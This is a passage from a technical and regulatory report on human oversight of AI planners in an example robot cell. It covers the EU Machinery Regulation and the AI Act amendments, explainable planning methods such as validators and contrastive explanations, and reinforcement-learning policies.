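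Checklists are inexpensive, and two assessors with the same list should reach the same result. They also suit the ISO/IEC rule that requirements must be objectively verifiable. Small companies benefit most from clear criteria because they can rarely afford a compliance department. But a company can satisfy every item without having effective oversight. The warned students in the spacecraft simulation would have passed the item on automation bias, but 80% of them overlooked the first fault the automation missed. A longer list would not obviously help, since Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding items indefinitely, even specifying the maximum length of an overseer's shift.

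An empirical test measures what the law is trying to achieve and can show which of two screen designs helps operators more. Its main drawback is cost, since a plant needs people who can design and interpret such studies, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, such as after every software update or change of staff.

Testing how reliably an operator in the example cell catches unsafe plans would take many trials. An operator who misses 10% of unsafe plans has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 in a row, so 29 catches out of 29 are fairly good evidence that the true miss rate is below 10%. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 unsafe plans without a miss. If one plan in 40 is unsafe, which might be realistic, the operator would have to review 29 × 40 = 1,160 plans to see 29 unsafe ones. At 20 plans per shift, that takes 58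 shifts. The plant could save time by showing mostly unsafe plans, but operators would soon become suspicious and do better than on an ordinary day.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, companies could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterwards as the best one possible. They suggest combining the approaches, for instance by using an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear result. It would be better to base the decision to test on how much the plant relies on the person. At the milling machine, the light curtain protects the worker, so a checklist and a few practice failures may be enough. At the cleaning tank, the plant may be claiming that the operator's response to an alarm cuts the risk of fire by a factor of 10. That claim assumes a miss rate of at most 10%, and the plant should have to measure that rate.

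## European machinery law from 2027

Only a contract or a law can oblige a plant to measure how well its operators supervise a planner, or to follow any of the standards described so far. From 20 January 2027, the most important law in Europe for the example cell will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. One of its provisions comes closer to a duty to explain a planner's decisions than anything in the standards on functional safety, machinery or security. In July 2026, the EU decided to move its rules for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act and into this regulation.

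### How the law gives standards their force

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, which are mandatory but broad. For example, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, but the manufacturer decides how to prevent this. Manufacturers have an incentive to follow harmonised standards because a machine that conforms to them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

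The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. The contents list of the robot cell standard, ISO 10218-2, mentions neither AI nor planning, so a cell could meet the whole standard and still breach a requirement for self-evolving machines. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), experts were checking about 670 existing standards against the new regulation. The Commission will list them again with restrictions where necessary, particularly for new requirements such as those on AI.

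At the same meeting, France argued that the draft revision of ISO 12100 accepts alternatives to physical guards where the regulation requires guards. The participants broadly agreed that the draft needed to change.

### Does a planner make a machine self-evolving?

The new provisions on AI cover machines whose behaviour or logic is at least partly "self-evolving" and whose autonomy can vary. The regulation does not define these terms. Its introductory recitals describe machines that work on defined tasks in structured environments but can learn new actions.

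A planner that keeps learning in operation clearly fits this description. An explicit-model planner is a harder case, since its model and search method stay the same and it changes its plan only because the drill has broken. But the robot does something that nobody specifically programmed, and the planner's autonomy varies with the approval setting. The wording gives some support to including such planners, because the list of products that need third-party assessment is limited to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and Annex III has no such limit.

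The narrower view still seems slightly better for a planner with a fixed model, because "evolving" suggests a lasting change in the system itself. But a supplier would be unwise to rely on it, especially since a planner with an explicit model can meet most of the provisions with little effort.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. It must also cover interactions between machines that work together as a whole, whether or not they are self-evolving. The robot, drill and milling machine in the example cell work together in this way, so the assessment must include a planned milling route.

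### Telling operators what the machine will do and why

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III requires manufacturers to take certain ergonomic principles into account. One of them, in point (g), is to adapt self-evolving machines, where relevant, to communicate planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, "such as what it is going to do and why". Three possible messages from the cell show how much this might demand:

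- "New plan active" gives neither the action nor the reason.
- "Robot will deliver to the milling machine in 30 seconds" gives only the action.
- "Drill broken. Robot will deliver to the milling machine in 30 seconds. Keep clear" gives both.

The message also has to reach operators, whom Annex III defines broadly as those who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move machinery. The worker who loads the milling machine operates part of the cell, so a message shown only in the control room would probably not be enough. The provision concerns planned actions, so the explanation has to come before the robot moves.

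The duty has limits. It is one of several principles for reducing discomfort, fatigue and stress, it applies only "where relevant", and the action and the reason are examples of what to communicate. The regulation also accepts that the state of the art may prevent a manufacturer from fully meeting a requirement, in which case the machine must come as close as possible. A supplier whose planner is a large neural network could use this to defend a vague reason, but a supplier whose planner uses an explicit model hardly could, because the planner's data includes the failed drill.

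Point (g) does not specify whether the reason must be a rationale or only a justification, as ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines those terms. In ordinary language, a machine that communicates why it will do something gives its actual reason, so a supplier should provide a rationale.

Another principle in the same section is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This is a good argument against making an operator spend eight hours reading every new plan in case one is dangerous.

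### Movement limits, records and correction

Section 1.2.1 contains three requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines.

| Requirement | Effect in the example cell | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | The robot cannot go to the milling machine if the manufacturer defined its space as the drill, washer and inspection station | A worker may be standing inside the permitted space |
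| Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which are kept for one year | A software-based safety controller records why it stopped the robot | The planner's choice of milling is not covered unless the planner performs a safety function |
| It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to maintain its inherent safety | An engineer can bar the milling route without waiting for the supplier | The regulation does not specify who makes the correction, or how fast |

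The first requirement resembles a legal duty to stay within the assessed range, but it is narrower. It limits tasks and space but does not cover the order of steps or what people nearby are doing. A manufacturer can close this gap by defining the task precisely, for example as "deliver to the milling machine while the interlocked door is closed".

The records may be used only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither an injured worker nor the plant's own engineers could demand them under this provision. The records must be kept for only one year, so if a worker fell ill from solvent vapour two years after a faulty decision at the cleaning tank, the record might no longer exist. A separate rule for all machines requires a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years, with the same restriction on its use. A plant that wants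 to learn from its planner's decisions should require a log for that purpose in the purchase contract.

The third requirement is broader than an emergency stop, because stopping a robot does not correct the rule that sent it to the wrong place. It could overlap with the powers to override and reverse in Article 14 of the AI Act, but the Machinery Regulation does not list them.

### Rules that apply to every planner

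Several requirements apply even if a planner does not make the cell self-evolving. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could lead to a hazardous situation. A planner that could shrink the light curtain's detection zone to save time would therefore be unlawful. Emergency stops must be a backup to other safeguards, so a supplier cannot rely solely on an operator pressing one to protect workers.

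Automatic replanning is lawful in principle. In automatic mode, a machine may change its operating conditions without human intervention as long as this does not lead to a hazardous situation, and a new route arguably counts as such a change. The law thus does not require a person to approve each plan, but the manufacturer must ensure that plans made without approval are safe.

A plant that adds a planner to an existing cell may legally become the cell's manufacturer if the addition is a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength.

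Suppose the cell's robot originally served only the drill, and the plant installs a planner that also sends it to the milling machine. The worker there needs a light curtain, which engineers have to connect to the safety controller. The plant has made a substantial modification, so it has to assess the affected machinery, document it and declare that it complies. If the original manufacturer had planned for the milling route and protected the worker, using that route after a drill failure would not be a modification. This is a further reason to approve a planner's range in advance instead of treating each plan as a change.

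### Machine-learning safety components and third-party assessment

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but those making products listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. Part A includes safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machines with such systems built in.

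| Part of the cell | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only looks for the fastest route | None | The cell's manufacturer, as part of the whole machine |
| Ordinary light curtain | Part B | Its manufacturer, if it applied harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Camera that stops the robot and keeps learning to recognise people | Part A | A notified body |
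| Camera that stops the robot with a model trained beforehand and then frozen | Disputed | A notified body, if "self-evolving" includes training before sale |

If a machine has such a system built in, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). The manufacturer of the cell could still assess the robot, the fence and the planner.

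The case of a camera whose model is frozen after training matters most in practice, because the vast majority of AI systems in use adapt their parameters only during training, before deployment (Intertek, 2025). If "self-evolving" means learning in use, most AI safety functions would not need assessment by a notified body. That reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, since a frozen model no longer evolves, and its developers, rather than the model itself, directed its training. But it would leave the category almost empty, because few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning when the regulation forbids changes that could create a hazard.

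The Commission's guide to the regulation is meant to help, but it will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026. It did not endorse the chapter on AI safety functions, because the editorial group had not fully agreed on it. Until the editorial group agrees, the maker of a camera with a frozen model would be wise to plan for assessment by a notified body.

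### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act's Annex I lists other EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. For those under Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the product law has to contain corresponding requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

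The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules the European Parliament and the Council empower it to adopt. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system itself, including logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14), as well as its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to other regulated products.

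The list omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to competent people, and employers to inform workers before using it. The Commission could therefore complete its task without placing these duties on factories that use these systems. Member states may still set their own rules to protect people who use machinery.

The AI Act also remains fully relevant for some planners. IBF Solutions notes that a system in a machine can still be high-risk under the Act's Annex III because of how it is used. That annex includes systems that allocate work based on people's individual behaviour or traits. If the example planner gave manual loading jobs to whichever worker had been fastest the previous week, it would probably qualify, and the high-risk rules would apply from 2 December 2027.

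Until the machinery law has its own harmonised standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act. This currently helps little, because the first one the EU cited, the quality management standard EN 18286, would not help a supplier show that an operator can understand or reverse a plan. The drafts on logging and oversight, prEN 18229-1 and prEN 18229-3, would be more useful if the EU cites them in time.

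### Is the example planner a safety component?

AI built into a machine is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a safety component and the machine requires third-party assessment. The July 2026 amendment redefined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function (its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property) or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

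The first argument against including the planner is that its purpose is to finish housings quickly. Under Recital 7, systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation do not fulfil a safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes systems used solely for non-safety-related aspects of such tasks. The legislators also wanted to narrow the high-risk category. If any software that can send a robot to the wrong place were a safety component, almost every control program that uses AI would qualify, and the amendment would have achieved very little.

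The argument for including it relies on the second half of the definition, which doesn't depend on purpose. Article 6(1b) confirms that systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are safety components despite the exclusion. Recital 7 deals mainly with safety functions, and in any case a recital cannot override an article. It is also not obvious that choosing where a robot goes is "non-safety related" when a worker may be standing there.

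Much depends on what counts as a malfunction, and the legal definition does not settle this. When the drill broke, the planner did what its developers had specified and found the fastest remaining route in a model that left out the worker. If a malfunction is a departure from the specification, there was none. Functional safety engineers would be more likely to see one, because they treat mistakes in a specification as a major source of failures.

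It is also unclear whether to judge the danger with or without the other safeguards. With a working light curtain, a bad plan normally just stops the robot and delays a housing, but without one the robot could crush someone's hand. The better reading is that the planner is a safety component where people's safety depends on its choices, but not in a cell where independent safety functions cover every route. Awkwardly, the same software can then have a different legal status in two plants. A supplier can reduce the uncertainty by stating in the instructions that the planner may command only movements with independent protection.

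For the example cell, the answer may not matter in practice. Neither industrial robots nor metal milling machines are on the Machinery Regulation's list for special assessment, so the planner would probably not be high-risk under Article 6(1), even as a safety component. It could be high-risk if the worker loaded a metal press by hand, because many such presses are in Part B of that list.

The Machinery Regulation has its own, narrower definition of "safety component". Among other conditions, the component must be designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, be placed on the market independently and endanger people if it fails. An optimising planner does not meet the first condition. The delegated acts will nevertheless use the AI Act's classification, so manufacturers will have to work with both definitions. The European Commission's *Statement of the Commission* (2024) envisaged guidance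 on "safety component" and "safety function" more than two years before the amendment.

### Double assessment and the interim period

The main argument for moving machinery out of the AI Act's regime was that two laws would regulate the same safety component. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment of the AI component under the AI Act in addition to the assessment of the complete machine.

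This benefit is real but smaller than it may seem, because the AI Act already made its requirements part of the product's existing assessment for laws in Section A. Before the change, the notified bodies' guidance also let a machinery body check those requirements without becoming a full notified body for AI. Manufacturers would often have had one procedure even without the change, but they would still have had to follow two sets of requirements, standards and definitions.

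Industry also wanted more time. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), associations for construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and material handling complained that it was still unsettled which AI systems need a notified body. The answer affects a machine's basic architecture, so a manufacturer that guesses wrong may have to redesign the machine. The associations asked to postpone third-party assessment of AI systems until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had resolved the question. The guide's drafters were still discussing it in October 2026, so the postponement would have lasted until late 2028 at the earliest. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that an updated version of the associations' paper, published in March 2026, dropped the request without giving reasons.

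The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay. It argued that independent assessment is crucial for AI in safety functions and that notified bodies can qualify for this work without harmonised standards, by showing that their staff are competent and by testing models. It also warned that buyers would struggle to tell which machines met the stricter rules. The July 2026 amendment kept the third-party requirement, which still applies from January 2027.

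ETUC's reasoning is also relevant to the gap that the amendment created. For about 18 months, from 20 January 2027 to 2 August 2028, manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on planned actions, movement limits and records. They will not yet have to meet an equivalent of Article 14, which would include enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The same delay applies to other regulated products, so machinery workers are not worse off than others during this time.

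If the delegated acts came late, there would be a gap during which the AI Act's high-risk requirements applied to other products but not directly to machines. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. To meet the deadline, the Commission therefore has to adopt the acts by early June 2028, or by early April if there is an extension, unless both institutions waive this period. Manufacturers will then need time to redesign their machines. On 11 November 2026, IBF Solutions still described the acts, and a request for accompanying standards, as "envisaged".

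## A planner that reasons over an explicit model

The Machinery Regulation suggests that an operator should be able to learn what the cell will do next and why, which is possible only if someone can find out the planner's reasons. This is easiest with an explicit-model planner, because anyone who doubts a plan can change one line of the written description, run the search again and see whether the plan changes. The result is exact for the description, which may omit something important in the cell.

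### States, actions and plans

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, use the classical form of a planning problem, to which planners for real equipment usually add costs. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, such as "housing at the drill" and "drill works". The problem consists of an initial state *I*, a set of goal facts *G* and a set of actions. Each action *a* has

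- preconditions, pre(*a*), which are facts that must be true before it can start;
- effects, which are the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*);
- a cost, *c*(*a*), which here is its duration in minutes.

An action *a* can run in a state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*). Running it produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is *s* without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A sequence of actions is valid if each action can run in the state the previous one produces and the final state contains all of *G*. The planner searches for the valid sequence with the lowest total cost.

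The example cell needs five kinds of action.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Housing at the old place | Housing at the new place and no longer at the old one | 1 |
| Drill | Housing at the drill; drill works | Housing has holes and is no longer clean | 6 |
| Mill | Housing at the milling machine; machine free | Housing has holes and is no longer clean | 9 |
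| Wash | Housing at the washer | Housing is clean | 3 |
| Inspect | Housing at the inspection station, with holes, and clean | Housing is inspected | 2 |

At the start, the housing is at the raw stock, the drill works and the milling machine is free. The goal is the fact "housing is inspected". The two routes reach it as follows.

| Step | Minutes elapsed, by drill | Minutes elapsed, by milling machine |
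|---|---|---|
| Move to the machine | 1 | 1 |
| Make the holes | 7 | 10 |
| Move to the washer | 8 | 11 |
| Wash | 11 | 14 |
| Move to the inspection station | 12 | 15 |
| Inspect | 14 | 17 |

No valid plan can take less than 14 minutes. Every plan must include inspection, which requires a clean housing with holes, so it must also include washing and either drilling or milling. These steps happen at three different stations, and the housing starts at the raw stock, so it must move at least three times. Even with the faster of the two machines, the steps and moves take 14 minutes in total. When the drill fails, the fact "drill works" is removed from the state, leaving only milling, and the same argument gives a minimum of 17 minutes.

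Small mistakes in such a model can have large effects. If the engineer forgot to specify that drilling makes the housing dirty, the planner could send it to the washer before the drill, since that order also takes 14 minutes. The housing would then arrive at inspection covered in chips.

### From equipment descriptions to plans

Few production engineers know how to write a planning problem. In *Automated Process Planning Based on a Semantic Capability Model and SMT*, Köcher, Vieira da Silva and Fay (2023) generate the problem from machine-readable descriptions of what each piece of equipment can do (its capabilities). For example, a drilling capability may be limited to holes of up to 50 millimetres. A transport capability requires the product to be where the vehicle is, and assures that the product is at the target position afterwards. The software turns requirements into preconditions and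 assurances into effects. It also has to recognise when two suppliers use different names for the same part.

A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the resulting constraints at once. The constraints require that a capability run only if its preconditions hold, that its effects follow, and that nothing else changes. The software begins with a single time step and adds another whenever the solver finds no solution, up to a set limit. This produces a plan with the fewest time steps, which is not always the fastest plan. Both routes through the example cell have six steps, so this method would not favor the drill. With a limit of five steps, it would report finding no plan, even though one exists.

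The 2023 paper contains no evaluation, but test cases and computing times are available for a related planner. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (Nabizada, Wirt and colleagues, 2026) generates planning problems from Asset Administration Shells, a standard digital format for describing industrial equipment. The planner had to find the shortest way to make and ship one thermometer in a model of a laboratory plant with 30 conveyor segments, seven stations and four carriers. The test covered four layouts, which differed only in which of two shortcuts across the conveyor ring were available. The plan took 35 steps with the lower shortcut, 59 with only the upper one and 65 with neither. The product travelled around the outer ring every time, and the shortcuts helped because empty carriers could use them to get out of its way.

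Generating the planning problem took about 0.3 seconds, and finding the shortest plan took between 6.8 and 219 seconds. An engineer comparing layouts can wait 219 seconds, but in the example cell that would be longer than the three minutes the planner saves by choosing the drill over the milling machine. Planners that accept any valid plan are faster but may miss the best one. Nabizada and colleagues worked only with models and did not run the plans on a physical plant. Their planner does not yet handle durations.

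In their research agenda, Köcher and colleagues make explainability one of six requirements for production planners. They want workers and managers to trust a new planner the way they trust the current planning system. They also want people to be able to recognise and correct the planner's errors, which is a more useful requirement than trust because a plant can test it.

### Checking a plan with a separate program

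A validator is a program that checks a finished plan. It starts from the initial state, tests the preconditions of the first action, applies its effects and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it tests whether the goal is true. If the planner missed the message about the broken drill and still proposed the drill route, the validator would stop at the second step because "drill works" is missing from the state. *Explainable Planning* (2017) notes that the validator VAL can already show users why an action cannot run at a given point.

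If different people wrote the validator and the planner, the two are unlikely to contain the same programming errors. A successful check is then good evidence that the plan is valid in the model. But it does not show that the plan is the fastest, since the milling route is valid even when the drill works. The validator also uses the same model as the planner, so it cannot detect anything the model leaves out.

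### "Why not wait for the drill?"

People who question a plan usually have an alternative in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans for three tasks and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of all the questions asked why the plan did one thing rather than another. The answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation. Krarup and colleagues produce it in five steps:

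1. The user picks a type of question from a list and fills in the details.
2. The software turns the user's alternative into a constraint and adds it to the model.
3. The same planner solves the changed problem.
4. The validator VAL checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The screen shows both plans side by side, with their costs and differences.

Suppose the drill is broken. The model needs one more action, "wait for the repair", which takes 20 minutes and makes "drill works" true again. When the operator asks why the plan doesn't wait for the drill, the software adds a new fact, "drilling done", which only drilling can make true, and includes it in the goal. The best plan is now to wait and then take the drill route, for a total of 20 + 14 = 34 minutes, compared with 17 by milling machine. Waiting would be better only if the repair took less than three minutes, so an operator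 who knows that someone just has to reset a fuse has a good reason to object.

Other types of question lead to other constraints. The table shows how often the study's participants asked each type and what the answer would be in the cell while the drill is broken.

| Type of question | Times asked | Question in the cell | Best plan with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do A, rather than not do it? | 75 | Why use the milling machine? | 34 minutes, by waiting for the drill |
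| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why go to the milling machine first, rather than the washer? | 18 minutes, by passing through the washer without washing |
| Why do A after B, rather than before it? | 10 | Why wash after making the holes, rather than before? | 21 minutes, by washing twice |
| Why do A now, rather than later? | 6 | Why not leave in 10 minutes? | 27 minutes |

The 18-minute plan satisfies the constraint, but it adds a pointless detour when the operator presumably wanted to know about washing first. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, describe the same problem with two packages and two trucks. A user who wants to keep one truck in reserve asks for the first package to go in the other truck. The planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. They also tried planning from the moment after the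 requested action. This approach produced a plan that used one truck, but in a variant of the task it still had an unnecessary driver walk for an hour to reach the trucks.

The extra searches are usually fast. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions about 12 standard planning problems, and for each problem, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds. However, the planner found no answer to 86 of them within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. A screen should therefore distinguish between "this alternative is impossible" and "the planner found no plan in time". Some questions led to better plans than the original, because the planner was not guaranteed to find the best one.

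### "Why not skip washing?"

If the operator asks why the housing has to go to the washer, the software forbids washing and searches again. It finds no plan, because inspection requires a clean housing, the housing starts out dirty, and only washing can clean it. In a cell this small, the planner can prove that no plan exists by trying every reachable state. But *Explainable Planning* points out that proving there is no plan is different from explaining why.

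One way to explain why a task is impossible is to find a minimal conflict, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were removed. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler et al., 2026) applies this idea to goals. In the cell, "housing is inspected" and "no washing" conflict, so the operator has to give up one of them. The same calculation shows why the task is impossible and how to make it possible.

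Sreedharan and colleagues look for the first necessary subgoal that the planner cannot reach. Their software removes details from the model until the problem becomes solvable. In the cell, it would ignore whether the housing is clean. Every plan in this simpler model must make the holes, bring the housing to the inspection station and inspect it. The software then returns to the more detailed model and tests these subgoals in order. The first two are possible without washing, but the third is not. The operator could read: "The housing can reach the inspection station, but inspection requires a clean part, and only washing can clean it."

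On five standard sets of planning problems, this took between 0.8 and 365 seconds on average when the software did not know what the user already understood. Quantities that change continuously, such as the cleaning tank's temperature, make the task harder still. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, notes that no method can always decide whether a plan exists for such systems, so a planner's failure may not mean the task is impossible. Sarwar therefore uses a separate analysis, within set bounds, to prove that no plan exists.

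A suggested repair needs more caution than an explanation. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system in which a language model explains a solver's conflicts and proposes changes, while the solver still makes the plans. In one test, the user wanted a depth of 2 millimetres, but the drilling module could only drill 5 to 10 millimetres deep. The system proposed changing the depth to 5 millimetres, which makes the problem solvable but produces a different part. For a second conflict in the same request, the system proposed removing the transport the user had asked for in two of five runs. In the example cell, the equivalent would be deleting the rule that inspection requires a clean part, a change an operator should not be able to approve with one click.

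### When the user and the planner have different models

Suppose an experienced operator expects the repair to take only 2 minutes. Waiting would then take 16 minutes, one less than milling. The operator may also believe that washing takes 4 minutes instead of 3, but this doesn't affect which route is faster because both include washing. A good explanation of the disagreement would mention the repair time and leave out the washing time.

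Finding such differences is called model reconciliation. In the early version that Krarup and colleagues describe, the software looks for changes to the user's model that would make the planner's plan the best one in that model too. The software needs a copy of the user's model to do this, and a plant is unlikely to have one. Krarup and colleagues instead let users ask about alternatives until they are satisfied, without trying to represent what the users think.

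Early model reconciliation methods correct the user. This makes sense if the maintenance department does need 20 minutes, but the operator may have better information. The system of Vieira da Silva and colleagues also lets the user correct the planner's model. When a user reported that a conveyor was defective, the system found the matching capability, asked for approval, removed the capability from the model and made a new plan. It produced a valid plan in all five tests that required it to adapt the model.

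### What users gained from explanations

Sreedharan and colleagues asked online workers which explanations they preferred of why a delivery plan was impossible. Of the 39 people whose answers passed a control question, 95% preferred a short explanation over a list of three failed plans. In a second study with 60 valid answers, about 75% preferred explanations that named the unreachable subgoal over a failed example alone. An operator's screen should therefore probably name the obstacle first, though preferring an explanation does not show that people understood it.

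Krarup and colleagues gave 20 people a warehouse plan to explore. All of them could ask for alternative plans, but the system highlighted the differences and costs for only half. That group asked more questions (an average of 5.1, compared with 3.7) and was more satisfied (a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3). Some still wanted the system to explain the rules behind the plan. The study did not measure whether anyone chose a better plan.

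The largest study also measured results. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon by choosing among 19 goals, many of which conflicted. About half picked questions from a fixed list and received standard answers. The others could ask in their own words, and a language model phrased the answers.

| | Fixed questions and answers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
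| Average score (highest possible: 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants with the highest score | 9 | 10 |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

People in the language model group found the explanations significantly more helpful, but their scores were not significantly better. Both groups received explanations, so the study is better evidence about how to present them than about whether to provide them. The language model correctly interpreted 91 questions in a sample of 100. For a plant, the study is a reason to start with fixed questions, which are easier to test.

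This study's participants were not factory workers, although the question types came from interviews at a manufacturing company. None of the three studies tested whether explanations help people notice a hazard that is missing from the model.

### The worker who is missing from the model

The plan that endangers the worker passes every check described so far. All its preconditions are true in the model, so the validator accepts it. It is also the fastest plan, taking 17 minutes rather than 34. An operator who asks questions about it will get correct answers, but none of them will mention the worker.

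The operator cannot ask the planner about the worker, because the method of Krarup and colleagues requires the user and the planner to share a vocabulary, and the cell's model has no term for people. The operator can still forbid the planner from using the milling machine for the next five minutes, which protects the worker without referring to them. Plants could record every question that the software cannot express, because each may point to something missing from the model.

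Once an engineer has noticed the gap, they can easily add the hazard by giving the model a new fact, "nobody at the milling machine", and requiring it for every transfer to or from that machine. A sensor has to supply the fact, and someone has to estimate how long the worker will stay. The best plan then depends on whether a worker is there and how long they are expected to stay.

| Situation while the drill is broken | Best plan | Minutes |
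|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the milling machine | Mill at once | 17 |
| Worker there for 5 more minutes | Wait for the worker, then mill | 5 + 17 = 22 |
| Worker there for an hour | Wait for the drill | 20 + 14 = 34 |

Waiting for the worker is faster than waiting for the drill if the worker leaves within 17 minutes. The explanations also improve. If the operator asks why the robot isn't going to the milling machine, the answer is now that someone is loading it.

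The rule should cover the other stations too. The 34-minute plan assumes that nothing happens during the repair. A planner that can run actions in parallel would finish in 33 minutes by moving the housing to the drill while the technician is still working on it, which would send the robot towards the technician's hands.

Even a complete rule in the model cannot replace the light curtain, because the worker may come back for a forgotten tool when the robot is already on its way.

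### Requirements for which the methods can supply evidence

These methods are most useful for requirements about the plan itself. For example, if an engineer restores "drill works" to the model and the planner switches from milling back to drilling, the drill's failure was a rationale for the milling route in the sense of ISO/IEC TS 6254, not just a justification.

| Kind of requirement | Evidence from the planner | What the plant still has to show |
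|---|---|---|
| Tell operators what will happen and why | The next steps, and the cost of the alternative | That operators understand the message in time |
| Stay within the assessed range | A check of every plan against the assessed steps, sequences and values | That the robot's controller rejects everything else |
| Reconstruct a decision after an accident | The stored model, state and goal, for a new search | That the sensor data were correct |
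| Assess a change before making it | Plans for the same orders with the old and new models | That the test orders cover the difficult cases |
| Identify the hazards | At most, questions that the model cannot express | A risk assessment by people who know the cell |

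## Planners built on learned and language models

When engineers discover that an explicit-model planner does not account for the worker at the milling machine, they can add one fact to its model and run the search again. They cannot correct a planner built on machine learning this way, because its choices come from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can read from those numbers what the planner treats as a condition for each step.

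### How reinforcement learning picks a step

Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, usually takes place in a simulated plant. One common version estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each trial action, it corrects the estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (*r* + best *Q*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

Here *r* is the reward for the action, *s*′ is the state it leads to, and best *Q*(*s*′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one trial moves the estimate.

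Suppose the reward in the example cell is −1 per minute, and the current estimate for moving the housing to the milling machine is −20. The move takes 1 minute, and the best estimate from there is −16. With α = 0.5, the new estimate is −20 + 0.5 × (−1 − 16 + 20) = −18.5. Over many trials, the estimate should approach −17, because the milling route takes 17 minutes.

Real plants have too many states to list in a table, so a neural network usually estimates the values. The trained software, called a policy, then takes the action with the highest value. According to *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025), training can take a lot of computation, but each decision takes little because the policy does not plan ahead when it acts. When the drill fails, the policy might calculate −17 for milling and −34 for waiting, and choose milling.

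The network contains no written rule that inspection requires a clean housing. The policy washes housings because trials without washing never reached the goal. The method doesn't need a complete mathematical description of the process, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes. This is part of its appeal, but it also leaves assessors without a description to read. If the simulation had no worker, the policy never learned to avoid one, and engineers have to change the simulation and retrain the policy.

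Engineers can still investigate a trained policy from outside. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a controller of industrial air compressors. It varies the inputs to find the values at which the controller switches a compressor, calculates how sensitive the output is to each input, and estimates how much each input contributed. In the cell, an engineer could raise the drill's reported temperature one degree at a time until the policy switches to milling. This would identify a genuine cause of the policy's behaviour, but only for the situations tested.

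Another option is to train a policy in the form of a readable program. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) does this for scheduling and notes that such programs are usually easier to verify than neural networks.

### How a language model picks a step

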